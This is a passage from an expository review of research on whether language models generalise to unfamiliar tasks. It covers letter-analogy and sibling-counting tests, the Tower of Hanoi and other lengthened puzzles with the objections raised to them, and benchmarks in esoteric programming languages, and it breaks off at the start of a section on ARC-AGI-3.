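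Webb and colleagues tested the idea with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run its own programs. Without being told to, it usually wrote code that looked up each letter's position in the new alphabet, and then worked out the rule itself. It solved 40 of 60 problems that used neighbouring letters and 30 of 60 that involved skipping a letter. People did about as well on the same kinds of problem, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 without code did much worse than people. The results were nearly the same with a second scrambled alphabet that the researchers made up, so the model had probably not seen the answers in training.

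One group of errors fits the counting explanation closely. On ten problems, GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by skipping a letter. It got nine wrong, and the one it got right was the only one where it used code to measure the gap between letters.

Some of the improvement may have come from writing out the reasoning rather than from the ability to count. The researchers told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length. Code also helped with only some types of problem. On the twenty problems that required correcting an out-of-place letter in a sequence, GPT-4 with code never gave the expected answer, though in sixteen cases it followed another rule that fitted the example.

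Lewis and Mitchell replied that these problems do not require counting. It is possible to see which letter follows b in a scrambled alphabet without knowing that b is the sixth letter. In their comprehension checks, GPT-4 named the next letter every time and the previous one at least 97% of the time. Similarly, Stevenson and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 identified neighbouring symbols about as well as neighbouring Latin letters, but its score on the analogies fell from 68% to 46%.

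Difficulty with counting is a good explanation for failures on problems that skip letters, but a weaker one for failures on problems that use the next letter. It doesn't explain the failures on number grids, because GPT-4 correctly reported where the blank was in all nine positions and still did badly when the blank was moved. Even the critics' results don't show that a model could never solve such problems. If code or written steps bring a model up to the human level, the original failure depended on the test conditions.

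### Alice's brothers and sisters

A model may also succeed or fail depending on details that should make no difference. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used a problem they call "Alice in Wonderland", which asks how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too.

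The researchers posed the problem at least 30 times with each of four pairs of small numbers. Most models released before mid-2024 were right less than 40% of the time, and several were never right. GPT-4 averaged 48%, but it was almost always right with one pair of numbers and almost always wrong with another. Asking it to think carefully did not remove this variation.

Nezhurina and colleagues consider the problem easy for adults and probably for children. A hurried person might forget to count Alice, but would presumably forget her whatever the numbers were. The swings are therefore better evidence of an unhumanlike failure than the low averages are.

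Three control problems kept the same sentence about Alice and changed only the question, to how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), how many siblings Alice has (N + M), or how many girls there are altogether (M + 1). Models that had failed the original problem did well on these, and most of the swings in their accuracy disappeared. The last control has the same answer as the original, so the models could count Alice among the girls and add one, but they did not reliably work out the family from the brother's point of view.

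Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, solved nearly all versions of the original problem. It also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but its accuracy fell sharply on a new version with both Alice and Bob in it. Nezhurina and colleagues had published the original a month before the model's release and suspect that it got into the training data. To show that this could produce the same pattern, they fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy on that problem rose from near zero to near 100%, but it still did badly on the version with Alice and Bob. This makes contamination plausible but doesn't establish it for Claude, and a month is a short time for a published problem to get into the training data of a model before its release.

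The fine-tuned Llama improved only on close copies of its practice items, which is evidence for a difference in kind under the tests set out earlier. But after a handful of examples, GPT-4 improved on base-nine sums it had not seen. The Llama experiment also used a small model and a single problem template, and Raventós and colleagues had shown how much the variety of training examples matters.

### Later models

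All the results so far in this section come from models released before 2025, none of which was trained specifically to reason. The size of GPT-4's drop in performance is therefore weak evidence about current systems, especially on tests that did not allow intermediate steps.

Nezhurina and colleagues tested reasoning models, mostly from late 2024 and early 2025. To reduce the risk of contamination, they replaced the published problems with three newer ones, including a version about male and female friends instead of brothers and sisters. On average across the three problems, the largest conventional models scored below 20%, most reasoning models with 32 billion weights scored between 30% and 60%, and OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70%.

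Most of the reasoning models' accuracy still swung between versions of the problem. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% on the problem about friends, and its accuracy depended heavily on the numbers in the problem, although it scored 97% on a standard test of much harder mathematics. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek's written reasoning scored 94% on the mathematics test and 0.3% on the friends problem. The swings were much smaller in o1-preview. The paper calls o3-mini's swings strong in one place and weak in another, so it is unclear how far that model had overcome them. Since OpenAI does not publish its training data, the researchers could not rule out that its models had seen similar problems.

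Better training thus raised the averages considerably and, in at least one model, reduced the swings, which is some evidence for a difference in degree. For the other tasks, Wu and colleagues, Lewis and Mitchell, and Stevenson and colleagues did not test reasoning models, so their results cannot show whether the drops in base nine, with scrambled alphabets or with a moved blank have shrunk or disappeared.

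### Jagged intelligence

Melanie Mitchell, who worked on the scrambled alphabets, describes this unevenness in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. The phrase means that a system does very well on some problems and fails on others that look much the same to a person. One of her examples is a word problem that researchers at Apple altered by adding an irrelevant detail. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, because the size of the five doesn't affect the count. All the models Apple tested did substantially worse when problems contained irrelevant details like this.

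Not every alteration has this effect. Nezhurina and colleagues note that GPT-4o still performed well when Mirzadeh and others changed details in a set of school mathematics problems. Adding an irrelevant remark that contains a number may do more harm, because almost every number in a textbook problem is needed for the answer. Schoolchildren learn to expect this too, so a fair test would need to measure how often they use the irrelevant number.

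Mitchell argues that a person's skill at one task is usually some evidence of their skill at similar tasks, and that this is much less true of models. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan tested a version of this claim. According to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), they showed participants whether a person or a model had answered a question correctly, and asked whether the same person or model would get a related question right. Participants made nearly 19,000 such judgements across 79 tasks. They predicted other people's answers well and models' answers much worse.

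People also gave more weight to a model's mistakes than to its successes. When mistakes counted for more, simpler models did better than very large ones such as GPT-4. A large model's good answers could lead people to rely on it for related questions that it got wrong.

These results show that models' strengths are distributed differently from people's, or at least differently from what people expect. They are weaker evidence of a difference in kind, because how predictable a learner is depends partly on who is predicting. Participants had spent their lives among people but only a year or two with chatbots, and Rambachan thinks their predictions may improve with experience. People aren't always good at predicting each other either. In Bilalić and colleagues' study, chess players overrated their peers.

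Someone who knew which conventions are common in the training data might have predicted that GPT-4 would add better in base sixteen than in base nine. It is much harder to see why anyone would have predicted that the same model would correctly count the sisters of Alice's brother when Alice has one small number of brothers and sisters, and almost never when she has another.

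## The Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles made longer

Researchers can also make a familiar problem harder by making it longer without changing its rules. Small models trained only on four-letter strings had failed completely on five-letter strings. In the June 2025 paper that Marcus was responding to, Apple researchers reported a similar breakdown in large commercial reasoning models.

### Apple's experiment

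Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that come in any size:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** A stack of n disks has to move from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, with no disk ever on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping.** In a row with one empty space, n red and n blue checkers swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour.
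- **River Crossing.** A small boat has to take n actors and their n agents across a river. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** Stacks of blocks have to be rearranged into a given order by moving only the top blocks.

The number of moves grows fastest in the Tower of Hanoi. The solver has to move all the smaller disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Checker Jumping with n checkers of each color needs (n + 1)² − 1.

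The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its standard model V3. They also tested other reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move. A solution did not have to be the shortest, but one illegal move made it wrong.

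On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote less. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored at or near zero. Marcus pointed out that in the Tower of Hanoi, Claude solved fewer than 80% of the seven-disk puzzles and almost none with eight disks.

The reasoning models also wrote more as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size at which they failed. They then began to write less, although most were far below their token limits. The decline was steepest in o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that there is a limit to how far these models can scale up their reasoning.

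The researchers then put the procedure for solving the puzzle in the prompt. Accuracy did not improve, and the models broke down at about the same puzzle size. This surprised the researchers, because carrying out a known procedure should take less work than discovering one. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the lead authors, told Marcus they were arguing that the models' process was not logical, judging from what the models wrote. They were not arguing that people have no limits.

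### A small error rate over many moves

A learner that knows the procedure will still fail on long puzzles if it occasionally slips. If errors are independent and each move is right with probability p, all m moves of a solution are right with probability pᵐ.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 255 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
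| 10 | 1,023 | below 0.001 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.04 |

Adding a disk roughly squares the chance of a perfect solution. A learner that succeeds 90% of the time at one size will succeed about 81% of the time with one more disk, 43% with three more and 3% with five more. A graph of success against the number of disks therefore shows a steep drop, even though the learner is no worse at any single move. Making errors ten times rarer only shifts the drop by about three disks.

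But success rates in the Apple results fell even more steeply than this. At a constant error rate, 80% success with seven disks implies about 64% with eight and 41% with nine, whereas Claude almost never succeeded with eight. A learner with an 80% chance of making 127 moves correctly would typically make nearly 400 before its first mistake, but with eight disks the models' first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50. Claude also sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks but made more than 100 correct moves with ten. If the error rate were constant, a mistake in the first 50 moves would be equally likely in both puzzles.

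The error rate must therefore have risen with the size of the puzzle, but that doesn't mean the models had lost the procedure. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small inaccuracies in a network's attention add up over the length of a task, and produce a wrong token only when their total passes a threshold. In one simple case of their formula,

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

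where c is the length of the task and r is a noise rate. If accuracy is 99% at some length, it falls to 68% at twice that length, 25% at four times and 7% at eight times. A constant error rate would give 98%, 96% and 92%. Their general formula fitted most of the results from about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, but failed completely in one case. They present it as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. A good fit shows that steadily accumulating errors could produce such a cliff, not that they did so in Apple's experiment.

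Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on a task that required no planning. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but when they answered without written reasoning, even the best was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns. Their accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes on later ones.

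Sinha and colleagues contrast this with people, who typically get better at a task as they repeat it. But earlier mistakes did not affect reasoning models, so it is doubtful that the effect explains their failures in the Apple study. Reasoning models could also continue for many more steps, with GPT-5 completing over 2,100 in a single response and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. On this task, better training let models complete more steps before failing, which favours the view that models and people differ in degree.

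An experimenter can test whether a model has lost the procedure by showing it a correct position from the middle of a long puzzle and asking for the next move. If the model still has the procedure, it should do about as well with twelve disks as with six. *LEAD* (2026) describes another way to separate the two kinds of failure. The experimenters give the model the best strategy and require it to write down the new position after every move. They can then tell a badly chosen move from a badly updated position.

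In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempting the puzzle with seven disks. The first 22 moves were correct, but the next put a disk on top of a smaller one. More invalid moves followed, and the output ended at move 63 with a statement that the puzzle was finished, although seven disks need 127 moves. The model may have lost track of the disks and never recovered. But six disks need exactly 63 moves, so it may instead have been following a memorised solution of the wrong length.

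### Objections to the experiment

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Lawsen says the model Claude Opus wrote most of it. One of its objections is that long solutions may not fit into a model's output. In another person's replication, a model had stopped partway, writing that the pattern continued but that it wanted to avoid making the answer too long. A simulator counts this as a failure, even if the model could have continued.

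At ten tokens per move, however, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the 4,095 moves needed for twelve disks. Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine disks, well before running out of tokens, and suggests they stopped because they misjudged their limits. Stopping early cannot explain illegal moves near the beginning of a solution. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the puzzles with more than twelve disks.

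Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection about output limits by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. When two copies took turns, they struggled with as few as four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution. Output limits were therefore not the main obstacle, although errors can still build up over many short requests.

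Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was more damaging. The original experiment included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues now report only smaller puzzles. They argue that their conclusion stands because most of the models failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for fifteen disks, instead of the solution itself. Nearly all the programs were correct, though there were only a few trials. This shows that the models could produce the procedure, but not that they could work it out themselves, since many textbooks and websites contain the same program. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test reasoning, and they compare using a program to using software in an exam on integration by hand.

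Marcus accepts that models can sometimes make up for their weaknesses by writing code, but says that even this is unreliable. He takes the study to show that language models are no substitute for conventional algorithms. He also quotes Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who had earlier found similar failures in OpenAI's o1. Kambhampati thinks that reasoning models learn to approximate the steps of an algorithm over longer and longer sequences, without reliably learning any single algorithm. He thinks they can still be useful despite this. If he is right, further training could keep increasing the length of puzzle a model can solve without ever teaching it the algorithm.

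The programs suggest that the models already knew the procedure, which would make it less surprising that supplying it did not help. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models clearly knew the plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, and that they failed in executing it. Shojaee and colleagues tried to answer this objection by repeating the test with Checker Jumping, whose solution is less well known. But the procedure they supplied was a search that tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends. Following it by hand could take far more steps than the solution has moves, so it was not the simple procedure that the argument requires.

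They also tested whether the random choice of words caused the failures, by having R1 always choose the most probable word. R1 then never solved the eight-disk puzzle, which it had solved 18% of the time with random choice. But the experiment has only one eight-disk puzzle, and without randomness a model will give almost the same answer every time, so the result amounts to little more than one failed attempt.

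### Later models

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of River Crossing, it had little trouble with puzzles that used a two-person boat, including the three-pair puzzle that most of the models Apple tested had failed. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It had the most trouble with a medium-sized puzzle that had five pairs and a three-person boat.

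In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026), six models from 2025 attempted nine kinds of puzzle at increasing difficulty. All of them solved the two lowest levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got past the fourth. GPT-5 Pro got furthest on Checker Jumping, but every model failed at the highest levels. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro were much steadier than the others on River Crossing.

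Utsho and colleagues expected a model with a real algorithm to get worse gradually, and one relying on rules of thumb to fail abruptly. They found abrupt failures and concluded that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb. But in the same paper, they use the formula pᵐ to explain why even a constant accuracy per move leads to a sharp collapse. Both explanations predict a sudden drop, so finding one doesn't show which is correct.

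Software around a model can remove most of the effect of length. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It divided the task into single moves, asked for each one repeatedly until one answer was a set number of votes ahead, and threw out responses that showed signs of trouble. Without such checks, a model would have to make fewer than one error in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of finishing. The model could evidently still find the right next move at twenty disks, but the software around it made the system reliable.

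### People on long puzzles

Neither Shojaee and colleagues nor Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave their puzzles to people. Marcus says that a bright, patient seven-year-old can learn the Tower of Hanoi with practice, and that many people make mistakes with eight disks, but he gives no figures. His comparison therefore can't show whether people's accuracy or the models' falls faster as the puzzle gets longer.

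A fair comparison would also need similar conditions. Someone with real disks can see where they are, whereas the models in Apple's experiment had to keep track of every position while writing a list of moves. The nearest human equivalent would be to write out all 255 moves for eight disks without touching or seeing the puzzle. A person who had a 99.8% chance of getting each move right would produce a perfect list only about 60% of the time.

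### Whether longer means less familiar

The Apple study is better evidence about long tasks than about unfamiliar ones. The rules and the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi are the same for eight disks as for three, and both are common in training data, but the complete list of moves becomes rarer as the number of disks grows. Making the puzzle longer therefore gives the model more chances to make a mistake, and also means it has probably seen the answer less often.

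Claude was nearly perfect on the 31 moves of the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, but failed on the 11 crossings of River Crossing with three pairs, usually by about the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that familiarity explains the difference, since larger River Crossing puzzles may be scarce on the web. But the Tower of Hanoi also requires less thought per move. In its shortest solution, every other move takes the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed direction, and each move in between is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk alone. River Crossing has no such simple rule when the boat is small.

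Gemini's results make rarity a less convincing explanation. Solutions for 100 pairs are presumably much rarer than solutions for five, yet Gemini did better on the larger puzzle. With a boat that holds four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back. Repeating this moves all 100 pairs in 197 crossings without separating an actor from their agent. The five-pair puzzle, with a boat that holds three, is shorter but has very few workable routes.

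To separate length from unfamiliarity, researchers could compare the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 127 moves, with an invented puzzle that takes as many moves and needs equally simple decisions. If a model did equally well on both, its failures on towers with more disks would be more likely to come from length. If it did much worse on the invented puzzle, and people given the same written instructions did not, that would support the critics' claim about unfamiliar tasks.

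## Programming in languages a model has rarely seen

Researchers can also keep a problem short and change only the programming language the model must answer in. Adding two numbers takes the same reasoning in any language, so a model that has learned to program in general should need only the new language's rules, while one that has mostly learned what Python code looks like should need much more.

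### Five obscure languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets the same 80 programming problems in five esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes, puzzles or art. With enough time and memory, all five can carry out any computation that Python can.

- **Brainfuck** has eight one-character commands that act on a row of memory cells.
- **Befunge-98** programs are laid out on a grid, and the computer reads them left, right, up or down.
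- **Whitespace** consists of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- **Unlambda** has no variables, only functions applied to other functions.
- **Shakespeare** programs look like plays. The characters are variables, a flattering noun counts as +1, an insulting one as −1, and each adjective doubles the value.

On the code-hosting site GitHub, Python has about 340 times as many public repositories (collections of code) as Brainfuck, the most common of the five, and over 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare, the rarest. These counts are rough because they rely on labels that programmers add voluntarily. Model developers also have no commercial reason to train on such languages.

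The problems come in four difficulty levels, with 20 problems in each. The easy ones include adding two integers and reversing a word, and the hardest include multiplying matrices and converting Roman numerals. A program has to pass six tests to count as correct.

### What a Brainfuck program looks like

A Brainfuck program starts with every memory cell at zero, and each cell can hold a number from 0 to 255. The commands `>` and `<` move one cell to the right or left, `+` and `-` change the current cell by one, `,` reads a character and `.` prints one. Anything between `[` and `]` repeats until the current cell is zero. This program adds two single digits typed without a space:

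```
,>,[-<+>]++++++[-<-------->]<.
```

The first three commands read the digits into two neighbouring cells. Computers store characters as numbers, so a typed 2 arrives as 50 and a typed 3 as 51. The first loop subtracts 1 from the second cell and adds 1 to the first until the second is empty, which leaves 101 in the first. Each digit's code is its value plus 48, so the total includes 48 twice and the program has to subtract it once. It puts 6 in the second cell and subtracts 8 from the first cell six times. The last two commands go back to the first cell and print character 53, which is a 5.

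If the digits are 5 and 7, the same program prints a "less than" sign, because that is character 60. The test's version of this problem includes sums such as 999 + 1 and −50 + −25. Handling these takes about one line in Python, but a correct program here has to recognise minus signs, spread large numbers over several cells, carry from one digit to the next and print the answer one digit at a time.

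### Answering without running the code

Five models received a short guide to each language, with its commands and some examples, but had no way to run programs themselves. In Python and JavaScript, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems. In the obscure languages, scores ranged from 0% to 11%, and the models solved only easy problems.

Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 improved more in Befunge-98, from two solved problems to seven, but no other model's total in Befunge-98 or Brainfuck changed by more than one. Extra attempts also helped little. GPT-5.4 solved 2.5% of the Brainfuck problems with one attempt and 3.8% with eight.

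In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of the failed programs were valid code that did the wrong thing. In Whitespace, no model produced a valid program. Even when told to write only spaces, tabs and line breaks, the models added visible text, such as an introduction in English. Whitespace normally ignores visible characters, but the interpreter used to run the test programs rejected them. An interpreter that ignored them might not have helped much, since the spaces in an English introduction would still count as commands.

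These figures come from the current version of the paper, and those in earlier versions differ. The project page for *EsoLang-Bench* reports a score of 3.8% for the best model across all five languages, against about 90% in Python. An earlier abstract compares scores in the obscure languages with scores on standard Python tests, which have different problems. That abstract also concludes that examples in a prompt mainly activate what a model learned in training and do not enable genuine learning.

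That conclusion is too strong for a test that used the same three simple examples for every problem in a language. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) tested models on four other obscure languages. Researchers checked the models' solutions by hand and added the correct ones to later prompts. Accuracy rose from 17% to 31% in one language, Pyth, and from 51% to 65% in another, Minipy. The gains came from examples that resembled the new problem.

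### Agents that could run their code

Few programmers would expect to write a working program in a new language without running it along the way. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) therefore repeated the test with coding agents, which are language models equipped with software that lets them edit files and run commands, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

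Each agent worked through the 80 problems in a fixed order and could keep its files from one problem to the next. It could run programs any number of times on its own inputs and see the output and any error messages. It could then submit up to three programs per problem, and after each submission it saw how many of the six hidden tests the program had passed.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
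|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

The researchers ran each agent three times, and its totals in a given language never differed by more than two problems.

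Skill in Python did not reliably predict how well the agents did in unfamiliar languages. All six scored within 6.6 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether they can repair real Python projects. But Kimi K2.5 solved 79 of the 80 problems in Python and only four in Brainfuck, retaining about 5% of its Python performance, while GPT-5.4 retained 99%.

### Programs that write programs

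Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. The fourth problem was the addition of two integers, and its handwritten program of 1,884 characters failed. It then wrote a Python program that produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, and this passed all six tests. Sharma and colleagues call the strategy metaprogramming, and the prompt had not suggested it. It works as follows:

1. The agent writes a Python program, the generator, which gives every memory cell a name and keeps track of the cell that the Brainfuck program is using.
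2. It adds small functions that each write the Brainfuck for one job, such as emptying or copying a cell. To move from cell 3 to cell 7, for instance, a function writes `>>>>`.
3. It combines these into functions for arithmetic. Each decimal digit gets its own cell, so numbers can exceed 255, and the functions carry from digit to digit as children do at school.
4. It runs the generator, then runs the resulting Brainfuck program on test inputs.
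5. If the output is wrong, it corrects the generator and produces the whole program again.
6. It keeps the functions for later problems.

In a separate session with looser rules, Opus had to find the least common multiple of two numbers. It reused the method for greatest common divisors it had developed for an earlier problem.

Sharma and colleagues then told the two best agents to write the obscure languages directly. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved problems to 29, and Opus fell from 64 to 27. The agents did not need Python in particular. With generators written in JavaScript, GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems and Opus solved 63. With generators in Rust, they solved 79 and 55.

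The researchers enforced the ban by removing the agents' access to the command line. This also stopped the agents from using scripts for other purposes, such as automatically checking a program on many inputs, which may explain some of the drop.

### Advice and ready-made tools

Weaker agents might have failed because they never thought of writing a generator. To test this, Sharma and colleagues gave three of them detailed written advice drawn from Opus's work. The advice was to treat Python as a compiler, store each digit separately, build reusable functions for arithmetic and test unusual inputs. In another condition, the agents also received a library of working helper code.

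| Agent | Brainfuck: no help | With advice | With advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 of 80 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

A hint was enough for most of the students with the radiation problem, but these agents could not build the tools the strategy required. The library included functions for assigning cells, doing decimal arithmetic and printing numbers, the tasks that make up much of Brainfuck's difficulty, though it contained no solutions to the test problems. Sonnet's rise to 64 therefore shows that it could use good tools in an unfamiliar language, but is weaker evidence about whether it could learn the language.

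More test runs with the interpreter helped only some agents. When the researchers raised the limit from three runs per problem to 30 and then removed it, Opus improved in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, Sonnet improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku stayed near zero in both. Because stronger models of the same general type did improve, Haiku's scores can't reflect a limit on language models as such, even though they look like the plateau that would favour a difference in kind.

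### GPT-5.4 under different conditions

GPT-5.4 took part in both studies, so its Brainfuck results can be set side by side.

| Condition | Brainfuck problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, without running the code | 2 of 80 (2.5%) |
| Up to five revisions after seeing test results | 5 of 80 (6.2%) |
| Agent writing Brainfuck directly | 29 of 80 (36%) |
| Agent free to write generators | 79 of 80 (98.8%) |

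The rise from 5 problems to 29 doesn't measure the effect of feedback alone, because the first two results come from one study and the last two from the other, and the protocols differ. The agent in the second study had unlimited test runs, three submissions, its own files from earlier problems, a different guide to the language and different software around the model. Revision was easier in one respect in the first study, because the model saw the actual test inputs and expected outputs, which the agent never did.

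Access to an interpreter does not guarantee a high score either. The project page for *EsoLang-Bench* reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored 13.8% on Brainfuck when it could run its programs. GPT-5.4 was also running in Codex when it scored 98.8%. The harness also has large effects in tests with games.

Even so, the 2.5% result alone would have been good reason to suspect a difference in kind. GPT-5.4 solved every problem in Python and almost none in Brainfuck, and neither examples nor extra attempts helped much. But on the recovery test, the same model came within about a point of its Python score.

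### Adaptation or escape

One explanation of the agents' success is that they adapted through experience. A Python generator produces correct Brainfuck only if the agent understands what each Brainfuck command does. The agents could check their understanding by running programs and reading the errors. Problems also took less work to solve once an agent had reusable functions. Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with roughly half as many tokens as Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to Opus finding a reusable strategy earlier.

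A critic could answer that the agents did the difficult reasoning about cells and carries in Python, which is plentiful in their training data, and left only a mechanical translation into Brainfuck. GPT-5.4 solved 79 problems with generators but only 29 without them, which supports this. The strategy may also have been familiar, since GitHub lists 2,028 Brainfuck repositories and some of them may contain similar generators.

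The best evidence for adaptation comes from Shakespeare, the rarest of the five languages, which the strongest agents could write directly. No model solved more than two of its 80 problems in the first study, but as agents, GPT-5.4 solved all 80 and Opus solved 70. In their summary of the work, Sharma and colleagues say that banning generators barely affected scores in Shakespeare and Whitespace. The agents hardly needed Python for Shakespeare, so using Python can't explain their success there.

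The evidence from Whitespace is harder to interpret. According to the summary, agents solved the Whitespace problems without building a generator, but the full paper by Sharma and colleagues describes an 84-line generator that Opus wrote before its first one.

The two explanations are also compatible. People regularly turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, and programmers invented compilers to avoid writing machine instructions by hand. In Chollet's terms, Python belongs to the agent's priors, and using priors to handle a new task is not a failure to generalise. A generator also works on problems the agent has not yet seen, which a store of memorised Brainfuck programs would not.

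The strategy requires a familiar tool that can produce the necessary output, and either a written description of the unfamiliar language or enough trial and error to work one out. Python would help less if an agent had to respond move by move to something it could not simulate.

Researchers could test the two explanations by letting an agent solve many Brainfuck problems with generators and then asking it to write new programs by hand. If it had learned Brainfuck itself, it should do better than an agent without that practice. The agent would need to keep its notes, since its weights would not have changed.

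### Rare languages and difficult ones

A low score in Brainfuck could arise because the language is rare or because it is difficult. Its inventor wanted a language with the smallest possible compiler and did not intend it to be convenient.

The design of the languages explains the agents' scores better than their rarity does. Whitespace has only 125 repositories on GitHub, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck, yet all six agents had their highest or joint highest score in Whitespace, and five had their lowest or joint lowest in Brainfuck. Whitespace has commands that read, add, multiply and print whole numbers, so the main obstacle is producing the invisible characters. In Brainfuck, the programmer has to build all of these operations from steps of one, such as adding 1 to a value.

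Sharma and Chopra defend rarity as the cause by arguing that short exercises should not be too hard for models that can solve olympiad mathematics problems and have improved on published algorithms. But a Brainfuck program is hard in a different way from a proof, because it is a long string of symbols in which a single mistake can ruin everything after it. Assuming, for simplicity, a constant error rate, a model that gets 99.99% of characters right would write 1,884 characters without a mistake about 83% of the time, but 24,500 only about 9% of the time.

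Generators may also help because the agent only has to write a fairly short Python program, which then produces the 24,500 characters. Part of GPT-5.4's fall from 79 problems to 29 may therefore come from the difficulty of writing long programs directly, which would remain even if the model had seen as much Brainfuck as Python.

A language can be rare without being difficult. Researchers could replace all of Python's keywords and symbols with invented ones, which would make the code unfamiliar without making it longer or more intricate. If a model did well in that language and badly in Brainfuck, difficulty would be the main cause of its poor results in Brainfuck. Sharma and colleagues suggest inventing a new language for future work, partly to avoid contamination.

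### The missing human baseline

Neither study measured how well people do. While preparing the test, one researcher wrote correct programs for most of the problems in all five languages, using an interpreter and the same guide that the models received. The guide was therefore sufficient for at least one person. The researchers describe this as a check that the problems were solvable, and make no claim about how a typical programmer would do. They infer that the models fail because the languages lie outside their training distribution, but the person could run and correct each program, while the models in the first study could not.

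A fair comparison would give programmers who had never used Brainfuck the same guide, interpreter and three submissions as the agents, and record how long they took. Half of them could be allowed to write programs that generate Brainfuck, while the other half wrote it by hand. If the group writing by hand solved only about a third as many problems as the other group, GPT-5.4's drop would look much like the human one.

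## Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games that come without instructions, whereas the agents that programmed in Brainfuck had a written guide to the language. Players have to work out from the screen what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation released the games in March 2026 and also had people play them, so this test has a human baseline, which the programming tests lacked.

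### The two earlier versions

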